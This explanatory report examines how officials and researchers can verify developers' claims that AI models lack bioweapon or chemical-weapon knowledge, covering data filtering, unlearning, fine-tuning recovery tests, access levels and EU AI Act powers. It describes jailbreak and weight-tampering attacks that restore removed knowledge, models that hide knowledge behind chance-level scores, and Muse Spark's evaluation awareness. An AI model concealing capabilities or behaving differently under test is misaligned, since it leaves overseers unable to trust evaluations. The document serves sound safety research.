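# Legal powers to compel developer access for verifying AI capability-removal claims

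## Capability-removal claims and who can ask for proof

A capability-removal claim is a developer's statement that an AI model lacks a hazardous capability because of how the developer trained or altered it. The capability is typically help with biological or chemical weapons, and developers typically cite one of two techniques. Data filtering removes hazardous documents from the training data. Unlearning alters an already trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Whether outsiders can check a claim depends on what access a convincing test needs and who can get it.

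Meta gave a recent example on 8 April 2026, when it announced Muse Spark, the language model behind its Meta AI assistant. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta wrote that the model strongly refuses requests about biological and chemical weapons, and that this behaviour is "enabled by pretraining data filtering, safety-focused post-training, and system-level guardrails". *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the same day, describes protections that start with filtering the data and end with guardrails in the product.

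An official who had only those two posts could check very little. Anyone can ask Meta AI about nerve agents and watch it decline, but nobody outside Meta can tell which of the three measures produced the refusal. Meta does not state in either post what it counted as hazardous, how it found such documents, how many it removed, or how the model would have scored without the filter. The wording is also a little odd, because filtering removes knowledge rather than teaching a model to decline. A model that had never read about a pathogen would be more likely to answer a question about it incorrectly than to decline.

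Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, provides more evidence, and its results suggest that the model does not lack the capability. Meta judged that, before safeguards were added, the model likely reached the "high risk" category of the company's own framework for chemical and biological capability. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making bioweapons, Muse Spark scored 88.4%, against 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 90.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reached Meta's "possibly enabling" mark or better on 10 of 15 tasks modelled on the hard steps in a chemical attack. Yet the deployed assistant refused 98% of the harmful prompts in BioTIER, a biosecurity refusal test. These results are consistent with a model that has much of the relevant knowledge but refuses to provide it. Data filtering may still have removed some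 capability, but readers cannot tell how much without a comparison model trained on the unfiltered data. The report's list of chemical and biological safeguards includes refusal, resistance to attacks, deterrence of persistent misuse and monitoring of users, but not filtering, though Meta says the list does not cover every mitigation.

### Training, weights and access

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model and train it further. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The model learns unwanted abilities along with the ones the developer wants. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses the term *capability shaping* for reducing the unwanted abilities while preserving the rest. Its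 method filters tokens, the word fragments a model reads, while most filters drop whole documents. After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of data, which turns it from a text predictor into an assistant and teaches it what to refuse.

During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, which can behave quite differently. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports tests of several checkpoints of each model. Some were "helpful-only", meaning that Anthropic had removed the training that makes a model decline harmful requests. Different checkpoints did best in different domains, and on one virology task the finished, safety-trained models scored higher than the helpful-only ones. Anthropic included every checkpoint's scores in its final capabilities report, and judged how dangerous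 the models were from the release candidates and the trends it had seen during training. Anyone checking a removal claim should therefore ask which checkpoint the claim is about, and whether the developer tested that one.

Most people have no access to a model's weights. At best they have API access, which lets them send inputs to a model on the developer's servers and read its outputs. Those outputs reflect both the weights and any guardrails the developer has placed around the model. At launch, the public could use Muse Spark only through Meta's website and app, and Meta gave selected users an API preview.

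### Never learned, unlearned, or unwilling

Three AI models may all fail to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, each for a different reason. The first never learned the material, the second learned it but its developer later erased or suppressed the knowledge, and the third has the knowledge but refuses to share it.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually well-documented attempt to prevent a model from learning a dangerous capability. The team, at Anthropic, used experimental models, not any released Claude. A small classifier scored every training document for harmful content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The team removed documents that scored above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. For comparison, they trained a second model on an equal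 number of unfiltered documents. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the weapons questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, which is the paper's headline 33% reduction. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

A reader of that post can at least see what the team did and argue with it. One result should also make a checker wary of a filter's advertised accuracy. The classifier that did best on labelled test documents, scoring 0.96 out of 1, made the filtering less effective when the team added it as a second step. The resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real training documents differ from the synthetic ones they used to grade the classifiers.

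Unlearning starts from a model that has already been trained on the material. One family of methods runs training in reverse on the text to be forgotten. Another tries to locate the knowledge and disturb the weights there. Chen and colleagues preferred to filter the training data because, in the studies they cite, evaluators could often still draw out the supposedly unlearned knowledge, or the procedure damaged other abilities.

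A model that refuses to share what it knows still has the knowledge, and attackers try to extract it with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to trick a model into complying. In Meta's own tests, automated attackers that adapted over several turns got Muse Spark to break its content policy 44.6% of the time. That test covered all kinds of disallowed requests. On biological and chemical questions, Meta tried only fixed attack templates, and refusal rates stayed above 90%.

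The terms in developers' documents can mislead. In conditional training, for instance, the developer labels undesirable documents but leaves them in the training data. This is an intervention on pretraining data, but the model still learns the content, as Chen and colleagues point out, and a jailbreak may bring it out. The word "filtering" does not always refer to safety either. On its transparency page for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but does not claim in that passage to have removed a capability. On the same page, it treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, a level on its scale for chemical and biological risk, and applies the same protections as for Claude Opus 5.

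A checker can tell refusal from ignorance by testing a helpful-only version of the model, which is unlikely to refuse. If that version still fails, the remaining explanations are filtering of the training data, unlearning, or poor elicitation, meaning the evaluator did not draw out the model's best performance. Telling filtering from unlearning takes a recovery test, in which the checker fine-tunes the model within a fixed budget to see whether the capability returns. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study from the University of Oxford, the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, withstood up to 10,000 steps of such training. These tests cover only what is in the weights, and a model with a search tool can look up during use what its developer kept out of training.

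Developers care about the distinction because they set safeguards by capability. Anthropic released Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections and Sonnet 4 with the lighter "ASL-2" set because it judged that Sonnet 4 was not capable enough to need more. Part of the evidence was a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group, which had only basic internet resources, scored 25% on average, while the group that also had Sonnet 4 scored 42% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had decided beforehand that the risk was acceptable if a group with a model scored no more than 2.8 times as high as the control group. The ratio was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, which was close enough to the limit that Anthropic would not rule the danger out. When it switched on the stricter protections, Anthropic also wrote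 that it "may remove or adjust" them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the capability threshold.

Neither decision depended on a removal claim, but a removal claim would go through the same procedure. A developer who can show that filtering put a model below the threshold can argue for lighter monitoring, fewer blocked questions and looser security around the weights. If the claim is wrong, only those lighter safeguards keep users from the capability. When a model has the capability but refuses to provide it, everyone at least knows that the refusals have to work.

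### Four positions a checker can be in

Most people have only developers' published statements to go on when judging a capability-removal claim. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the Oxford study, objects in its blog version that some developers report safety filtering, including OpenAI for its gpt-oss models, but "none describe their filtering methodologies". Laws can require developers to publish more, as the EU's compulsory training summaries and some US state laws do, but readers still depend on what the developer wrote.

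Some checkers get access by agreement. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Anthropic ran no chemical-weapons evaluations of its own for the Claude 4 models and drew on analysis by these two institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it has had a formal partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration since February 2024. The agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information, and Anthropic does not publish the results, so third parties learn little beyond the fact that testing took place. Private evaluators work by invitation. Apollo Research tested a near-launch checkpoint of Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model, with Muse Spark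 often generating text saying that it was probably in a test. Evaluation awareness is a problem for all checkers, however they get access. Meta's follow-up found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with the hardware and skill can fine-tune the model without permission and check whether a removed capability returns. Filtering training data is particularly appealing for such models because users can strip out refusals, and the University of Oxford (2025) noted governments' worry that nobody can recall an openly available model after release. Developers of biological models such as Evo 2, which learns from DNA sequences, also filter out data on dangerous pathogens. Outside researchers, including Wei, Siegel and Henderson in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, have since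 examined how far that protection goes. However, by the time an outsider finds that a claim was false, the model is already publicly available.

In the remaining position, an authority has the legal power to demand documents or access whether or not the developer agrees. The leading example for AI models specifically is the European Union's AI Act.

### The AI Act in outline

The Act has two tiers of rules for models, which apply to "providers", roughly the developers who put a model on the EU market. The lower tier covers every general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, such as a large language model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the duties for this tier as documenting certain information and providing it to authorities or to companies building on the model,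 having a copyright policy, and publishing a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

The upper tier covers models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate a model by decision. Providers in this tier must address risks of large-scale harm, which the Commission says include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. A provider's claim to have filtered out weapons knowledge matters legally mostly in this tier, as part of its case that it has dealt with the risk.

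The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other AI systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Office's powers as requesting technical documentation, running evaluations, demanding corrective steps and issuing fines. Article 92 covers access to the model itself. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with providers to report possible violations. This could help verify capability-removal claims, since a developer's staff know whether a filter ever ran.

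Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 or, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, in other ways. The website's summary of the Code lists filtering as a possible safety measure, along with refusal training and monitoring. Before releasing a systemic-risk model, signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report on the risks they found and what they did about them, so a signatory that relies on filtering should explain it there. This Code is separate from the one on labelling AI-generated content, for which the Commission published a list of more than 180 signatories in August 2026.

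The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists 4/8/26 as the date Muse Spark entered the Union market. This evidently means 8 April, in American order, since it matches the date of the announcement. Meta therefore owed the duties from the model's first day, but the AI Office could not enforce them for almost four months. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

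## Testing whether removed knowledge comes back under fine-tuning

To run a recovery test, a checker chooses questions as a proxy for the hazardous knowledge, scores the model on them, fine-tunes it, scores it again, and compares the change with the effect of the same fine-tuning on other models. If the developer only suppressed the knowledge, the score tends to recover after far less training than it would take to teach the subject from nothing. The steps need different degrees of access to the model, and a careless choice at any of them can make a removal claim look better supported than it is.

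### Questions that stand in for the hazard

A test built on real weapons instructions would itself be hazardous, so evaluators use a proxy, usually the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Subject experts wrote its questions about knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. WMDP-Bio, which Meta ran on Muse Spark, has 1,273 questions on subjects such as dual-use virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

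A model can raise its score by guessing cleverly. *Deep Ignorance* found that always picking the longest option scores 46%, and that three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer options, without the questions. The paper therefore drops the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way and keeps the other 868.

The format of the questions matters even more. On the full set, the team's unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the model with the strictest filter scored 39.9%. On the 868 questions, the scores were 43.2% and 34.7%. In both cases, the filtered model kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. The team also ran a version that hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. On that version, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered one 24.4%, which is no better than guessing.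 Tricks for answering multiple-choice questions may account for some of the difference between formats, so a checker who reports a single score should say which version produced it.

The checker also needs to test unrelated knowledge, to distinguish a model that lacks one dangerous subject from one that a botched removal has left unable to answer anything. Researchers mostly use MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to physics.

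### The budget

At each step of fine-tuning, the model processes a batch of examples and the training software slightly adjusts the weights. A fine-tuning budget therefore has at least two parts, the number of steps and the amount of text, and a claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" means very little without both.

Published fine-tuning tests vary widely in length. *Deep Ignorance* lists ten earlier studies that used fine-tuning to bring out biology knowledge in models with more than a billion weights. The longest run in each study ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. *Deep Ignorance* itself tested up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. A developer could truthfully report that its model withstood fine-tuning after a test a thousand times smaller.

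The kind of text used for fine-tuning also matters. Businesses routinely fine-tune models on their own documents, and if training on harmless text brings the hazardous knowledge back, a customer could restore it by accident. A thorough test therefore includes one run on unrelated material as well as runs on material close to the hazard.

### Hidden facts and newly taught ones

If a checker trains a model on virology papers and it then answers virology questions well, the model may have had the knowledge all along, or it may have just learned it from the papers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separated these two possibilities by fine-tuning on some of the facts that a developer had tried to remove and testing on other, unrelated ones.

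They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Put plainly, somebody who studied the unlearned weights would learn nothing about the answer. If the true date had been 1949, those weights would not differ in any predictable way.

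Nobody can directly compute how much of the targeted knowledge remains in a large model's weights after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They split a set of independent facts into five groups of 157, fine-tuned the unlearned model on four groups (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. One of their sets pairs twentieth-century events with their years. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 does not help anyone guess when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. If fine-tuning on facts like the first restores facts like the second, the unlearning had only hidden the restored facts, which were still in the weights.

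The method depends on the facts being independent, which Deeb and Roger checked using invented birthdays for invented people. They applied the same fine-tuning to a model that had never learned any of the birthdays. After training on some of them, it reached at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above chance, so the fine-tuning had taught it little or nothing about the others.

They then tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, Meta's openly released model with eight billion weights. One ran training in reverse on the unwanted facts, another trained the model on wrong answers, and the third, known as RMU, scrambled the model's internal processing of hazardous text. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, fine-tuning brought accuracy on the unrelated facts back to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. The unlearned models had scored much lower before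 fine-tuning. Pushing one method so hard that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25% also did little to prevent this recovery.

The birthdays were the exception. Deeb and Roger had to teach them to the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them, and two of the three methods then kept the recovered accuracy below 35% of the original. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added late is more superficial and easier to erase. If so, a developer who demonstrates an unlearning method on facts added by fine-tuning will overstate how well it works on knowledge learned in pretraining, the usual source of hazardous knowledge.

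To check their test, the researchers also built a model that still held the birthdays but hid them, so that its accuracy fell from 98% to 35%. Fine-tuning on part of the set quickly raised it to 83%. They also tried the test on RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning harder, and matched the original model's accuracy after searching widely over training settings. A single failed attempt at recovery is therefore weak evidence that knowledge has been removed. The checker should ask how many settings the developer tried, and should count the best result rather than the average.

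### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a checker has an original model, a version of it after unlearning, and a third model that its developer trained from scratch on filtered data. Guessing on the test gives 25%. The original model scores 70% both before and after fine-tuning on facts unrelated to the test questions. After the same fine-tuning, the unlearned model scores 58% and the filtered model 31%.

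The original model's margin over chance is 45 points. The recovered share is how much of that margin each of the other models reaches:

- Unlearned model: (58 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 33 / 45 = 73%
- Filtered model: (31 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 6 / 45 = 13%

Most of the unlearned model's knowledge was still there. The filtered model had little to recover.

Without subtracting chance, the shares would be 83% (58/70) and 44% (31/70), and a model that only guessed would appear to have kept 36% of its knowledge. Deeb and Roger's 88% is a ratio that doesn't subtract chance, so it can't be compared with the 73% here.

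The filtered model's six points above chance may also be noise. On a test of 157 questions, a model that guesses will score within about 7 points of 25% in 19 cases out of 20, so 31% would be consistent with guessing. On 868 questions the range narrows to about 3 points, and six points would then reflect real knowledge. The filter might have missed some documents, for instance, or the model might be inferring answers from neighbouring subjects.

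The example assumes that the checker has an original model to compare with. For unlearning, that is usually the checkpoint from just before the procedure. A filtered model has no earlier version, so the proper control is a twin that the developer trained on the unfiltered data. Twins are expensive. The *Deep Ignorance* team's pretraining runs, all for models of 6.9 billion weights, were covered by a computing contract worth $476,000, and a leading commercial model costs far more to train. Without a twin, a checker has to compare the filtered model with an unfiltered model of similar general ability, or measure how much training it takes to reach a given score. Both are weaker evidence, because models that aren't twins differ in more than the filtering.

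### What comes back after unlearning

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran the broadest comparison. They applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama model with eight billion weights and saved several checkpoints for each, which gave them 65 models. They then tried eleven attacks on each model, five that only changed the prompt and six that tampered with the model itself, mostly by changing its weights.

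The original model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio. The best checkpoint from each of the eight methods scored between 24% and 32%, so the knowledge appeared to be gone under ordinary questioning. The strongest prompt attack raised those scores to between 27% and 39%. The strongest tampering attack raised seven of the eight to between 57% and 71%. By the formula in the worked example, it recovered between 71% and all of the original margin in those seven.

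The fine-tuning runs used no more than 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples added more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues fine-tuned on biology papers and did not use Deeb and Roger's split, but one step on 64 short excerpts is very unlikely to have taught a model virology.

The eighth method, TAR, was built to resist tampering, and its model reached only 36%. However, the model had also largely lost the ability to write, scoring 0.12 on MT-Bench, which grades long answers, against the original's 0.78. After testing six methods, *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (September 2025) concludes more generally that existing unlearning tends to be either recoverable or too destructive.

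Fine-tuning results are also relevant to models that users can reach only through an API. In Che and colleagues' tests, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed prompt attacks that the people building the defences had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65. A recovery test therefore gives a cautious estimate of what a clever user might extract by prompting alone, though it can be too cautious, since a model may keep knowledge that no prompt reaches. Deeb and Roger accept that removal is a stronger property than safety strictly requires, but defend it because resistance to jailbreaks is very hard to measure.

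Newer unlearning methods resist relearning better, at least when fine-tuning is limited. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests an addition to NPO, a standard unlearning method, on an open model with seven billion weights. With NPO alone, three passes of relearning raised the model's WMDP-Bio score from 26% to 51%, and in a separate series 60 relearning samples raised it to 63%. With the addition, 60 samples raised it only to 36%. The samples came from the same material that the method had unlearned, so the test doesn't cleanly separate recall from new learning.

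Other papers report similar results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports lower accuracy after relearning on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP and on Deeb and Roger's set of historical years. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports less recovery, though not necessarily none, after both harmful and harmless fine-tuning of a three-billion-parameter model. *RepSelect* (2026) has a particularly good test design because it keeps the relearning questions separate from those used for unlearning and for scoring, and continues fine-tuning until recovery levels off.

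By contrast, *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning. It proposes that whoever controls the weights reapply the unlearning after each round of fine-tuning, which takes little compute. That may protect a commercial service that lets customers fine-tune a model, but it complicates a recovery test run through such a service. If the developer reapplies the unlearning after the checker's fine-tuning without saying so, the checker will see a low score and conclude that the knowledge was never there.

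*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows why the checker also needs scores for general ability. On the cybersecurity questions, RMU lowered a seven-billion-weight model's score to 27.0%. Fine-tuning raised it to 42.4%, close to the original model's 43.0% after the same fine-tuning. Models treated with three methods that push the model away from the unwanted text stayed near 25%, but they had also fallen to about 25% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, so they were guessing on both sets of questions.

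One result in the same paper is harder to dismiss. A fourteen-billion-weight model that went through GradDiff, which trains in reverse on the unwanted text and normally on the rest, scored 24.5%, and only 27.5% after fine-tuning. It lost six points on MMLU, a real but limited drop. Yet multiple-choice scores can miss serious damage. In Che and colleagues' tests, a GradDiff model still scored 52% on MMLU but only 0.13 on long answers. Somebody should read what the newer model writes before anyone accepts its result as successful removal.

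The 2026 papers weaken the assumption that unlearning always fails, but they don't change the burden of proof. They report gains against fine-tuning budgets such as 60 samples or ten passes, on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *TamperBench* (2026), a shared suite of tampering attacks that scores both harmfulness and general ability afterwards, should make such claims easier to compare. For now, a developer who relies on unlearning should expect to show results from the actual model at a stated budget, because published results for the method aren't enough to support the claim.

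### What comes back after filtering

Models trained on filtered data resist relearning much better. *Deep Ignorance* trained models of 6.9 billion weights on the same amount of text, with and without filters, so that each filtered model could be compared with an unfiltered one. The strictest filter removed every pretraining document containing two or more terms from a list of specialist keywords, about 8% of the total. A more selective version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents, and screening all the training data this way added less than 1% to the computation required.

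The recovery test that followed was harsher than Deeb and Roger's because the team fine-tuned on the WMDP collection of biology papers, which includes papers that the test questions were based on. They were therefore trying to teach the filtered models the subject as well as uncover anything hidden. The filtered models were the most resistant in all but one of the team's tampering tests. By the team's account, they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models treated with the best post-training methods. When the team fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models' scores on the hazard questions did not rise. Circuit breaking, the strongest post-training method compared, quickly failed under the same harmless training.

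The team also tested whether the filtered model scored lower only because the filter had removed so much quiz-like text that the model didn't know how to take a quiz. They trained a filtered model and its unfiltered twin on almost 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents, with hazardous material screened out. Both gained about two points, the twin rising from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model from 33.9% to 35.8%, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

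Filtering failed when the team supplied the hazardous text in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Models trained with circuit breaking often could not answer even with the abstract, and combining the two methods protected better than either alone. No model resisted fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

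How much this matters depends on what the model adds. One argument is that a person who can give a model the right paper can also read it, so the model's help may be limited. That is persuasive for looking up facts, but less so for a capable model that can explain a paper, adapt it and find the next one by itself. If a product has a search tool, the checker should test it with the tool switched on.

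In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried a third approach, which confines the unwanted knowledge to a small part of the network and then deletes that part. When the model trains on text labelled as hazardous, only the reserved part may change. Once this pattern is established, hazardous documents that nobody labelled tend to change the reserved part as well, so the method tolerates labelling mistakes that would let hazardous text through a filter.

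One experiment used very small models of 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. It measured how much biology text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict biology articles as well as an ordinary model. After RMU unlearning, a model needed 13 million tokens. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well needed 92 million. A model whose biology-related weights had been deleted also needed 92 million.

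Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Recovery after unlearning took roughly a tenth as much biology text as the training set contained, and recovery after filtering or deletion took about two thirds as much. The latter is close to learning the subject again, as one would expect if the knowledge was absent.

Shilov and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. Their models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so they measured prediction error, which may not reflect what a model can do for a user. The method could still interest a checker because the same training run yields a version with the knowledge and a version without it. A developer who used it would already have a close substitute for the twin model that filtering doesn't normally produce.

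### What a pass leaves open

A failed recovery test is more conclusive than a passed one. If fine-tuning brings back removed facts unrelated to the fine-tuning data, those facts were still in the weights, and the removal claim is wrong. A pass shows only that one attempt, at one budget, did not bring back the knowledge the test questions measure.

A larger fine-tuning budget might recover the removed knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. It suggests that good training material may be the real obstacle, because WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But it also says that the relationship between effort spent on such material and the result is poorly understood. A checker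 should therefore match the budget to the attacker in the claim. A few hundred steps might be enough to test a claim about a careless customer, but not one about a well-funded group with expert help.

A different attack might also recover the knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that if an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might not expose the others, and the model would wrongly pass their test.

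Another limit is that *Deep Ignorance* built its keyword list from the WMDP biology papers and then scored the models on the WMDP biology questions. That is fair for a research comparison, and the paper is open about using the benchmark to define its target. But the filter and the test share blind spots, so a dangerous subject missing from the WMDP papers could have passed through the filter without affecting the scores. A checker can reduce this risk by writing questions that the developer has never seen. Chemistry also needs its own test, since all the WMDP results above concern biology or cybersecurity.

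WMDP-Bio also measures factual knowledge, and its scores do not show whether a model can troubleshoot a failed experiment, read a photograph of a culture or carry out a long task with tools. Deeb and Roger's control does not cover skills either. They could not split an ability such as coding into independent halves, and they removed the skill-based questions from their version of WMDP. Removing those and near-duplicates left only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Evidence about practical help has to come from trials with people, such as Anthropic's two-day planning exercise, or from tasks that resemble laboratory work.

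Finally, these results come from models much weaker than the ones officials will be asked about. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored about 53% on WMDP-Bio, against Muse Spark's 88.4%. Larger models may also learn more from the few documents a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately corrupted training data, which found that the number of bad documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same holds for hazardous documents, a filter that is adequate for a small model will not be adequate for a large one, and a developer can't use a recovery test of the small model to support a claim about the large one.

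## How much access the test needs, and whether an API is enough

A recovery test requires fine-tuning the model, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluators can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, which auditors call black-box access. They call fuller access grey-box or white-box, but disagree on which includes fine-tuning. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, put it at the white-box end. An agreement that promises "grey-box access" may therefore not allow a recovery test, so a checker should ask for specific operations instead.

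### Five levels of access

A checker with only the public API can refute a removal claim by getting the model to produce the knowledge. A few correct, detailed answers are enough, as long as they didn't come from a search tool. Refusals and wrong answers are weak evidence of removal, because an outsider can't tell whether they come from the model or the filters around it. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests may leave the checker with too few answers for a reliable score.

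At the next level, the developer switches the filters off and supplies a helpful-only version of the model. Charnock and colleagues would also let evaluators read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, which can help them tell a refusal from a real limit. This access is enough to refute a claim that rests on refusals alone. Meta never claimed that filtering had removed Muse Spark's biology knowledge, but if it had, the model's score of 88.4% on WMDP-Bio would have refuted the claim without any fine-tuning. A low score is harder to interpret, because evaluators can't tell missing knowledge from hidden knowledge.

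Fine-tuning on the developer's servers can expose hidden knowledge. The checker sends training examples, the developer runs the job and keeps the weights, and the checker questions the resulting model. If removed facts come back, and the training text did not teach them, the removal claim is wrong. If the facts don't come back, the checker still has to trust that the developer ran the job as asked.

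A checker who holds the full weights doesn't need that trust. They choose the training code, the text and the number of steps, and can try dozens of settings without asking anyone. They can also change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They can therefore refute claims that survive a short or clumsy hosted test. But to measure how much the knowledge has shrunk, they also need the original model. Suppose the unlearned model scores 26% on a four-choice test, where chance is 25%, and 40% after fine-tuning. If the original scored 70% after the same fine-tuning, the unlearned model recovered a third of the original's margin over chance (15 of 45 points). If the original scored only 42%, the unlearned model recovered 88% (15 of 17 points), and the original had little knowledge to remove.

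The checkpoint from before the removal provides that missing number. It also guards against a false alarm that *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes, in which fine-tuning on related material teaches a model facts it had never seen. Giving the checkpoint the same training shows roughly how much of a gain comes from the training itself. For a filtered model, a twin or a model of similar ability has to replace the checkpoint.

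Even with a good reference model, a checker can be misled by test questions that repeat the wording used for unlearning. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared unlearned models with a model that had never learned the facts. Some matched it on the phrasings the developer had used for unlearning, but still revealed the facts when the researchers reworded the questions. Among methods that penalise particular phrasings, rewording exposed remaining knowledge in 77% to 87% of the candidate models. The checker should therefore also ask for the unlearning data and word its questions differently.

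### Why a score of 26% settles nothing

Take a test of 1,000 questions with four options each. A model that guesses gets about 250 right, with a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000) = 0.0137,

or 1.4 percentage points. A score of 26% is less than one standard error above chance, and a guessing model would do at least that well about one time in four. So 26% is what a checker should expect from a model that never learned the subject, or from one whose developer really did erase it. It is also what a checker should expect from a model that has the answers but has learned to pick at random.

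A longer test doesn't help against a model that hides its knowledge well, because the model will score 25% on any number of questions. More questions do make a small gain over chance easier to detect. On 10,000 questions the standard error falls to 0.4 points, so a score of 26% would suggest a trace of real knowledge. A score far below chance is more informative. A model that scores 15% on 1,000 questions is seven standard errors below chance, so it either recognises the right answers and avoids them or has a habit, such as favouring short options, that happens to steer it away from them.

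Che and colleagues applied two unlearning methods, RMU and representation rerouting, to a model that scored 70% on WMDP-Bio. Each method lowered the score to 26%. Their strongest prompt attacks raised the RMU model's score to 34% and the rerouted model's to only 28%, but tampering with the models raised the RMU model's score to 57% and the rerouted model's to 66%. Prompting therefore underestimated how much knowledge remained in both models, and a checker limited to it would have wrongly judged rerouting the more thorough removal.

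### The argument over API access

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued against relying on API access. Voluntary outside audits of leading models were then mostly black-box, as far as the public knew. No set of questions can cover every input a model accepts, so the result depends on what the evaluator thinks to ask. Developers who know the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. The paper also shows that the dispute is partly political. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google told the EU there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

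A year later, Che and colleagues' recovery results supported the critics on unlearning in particular. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a serious case for API access. It treats API access as the minimum for any audit because this gives evidence about the system people use and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more.

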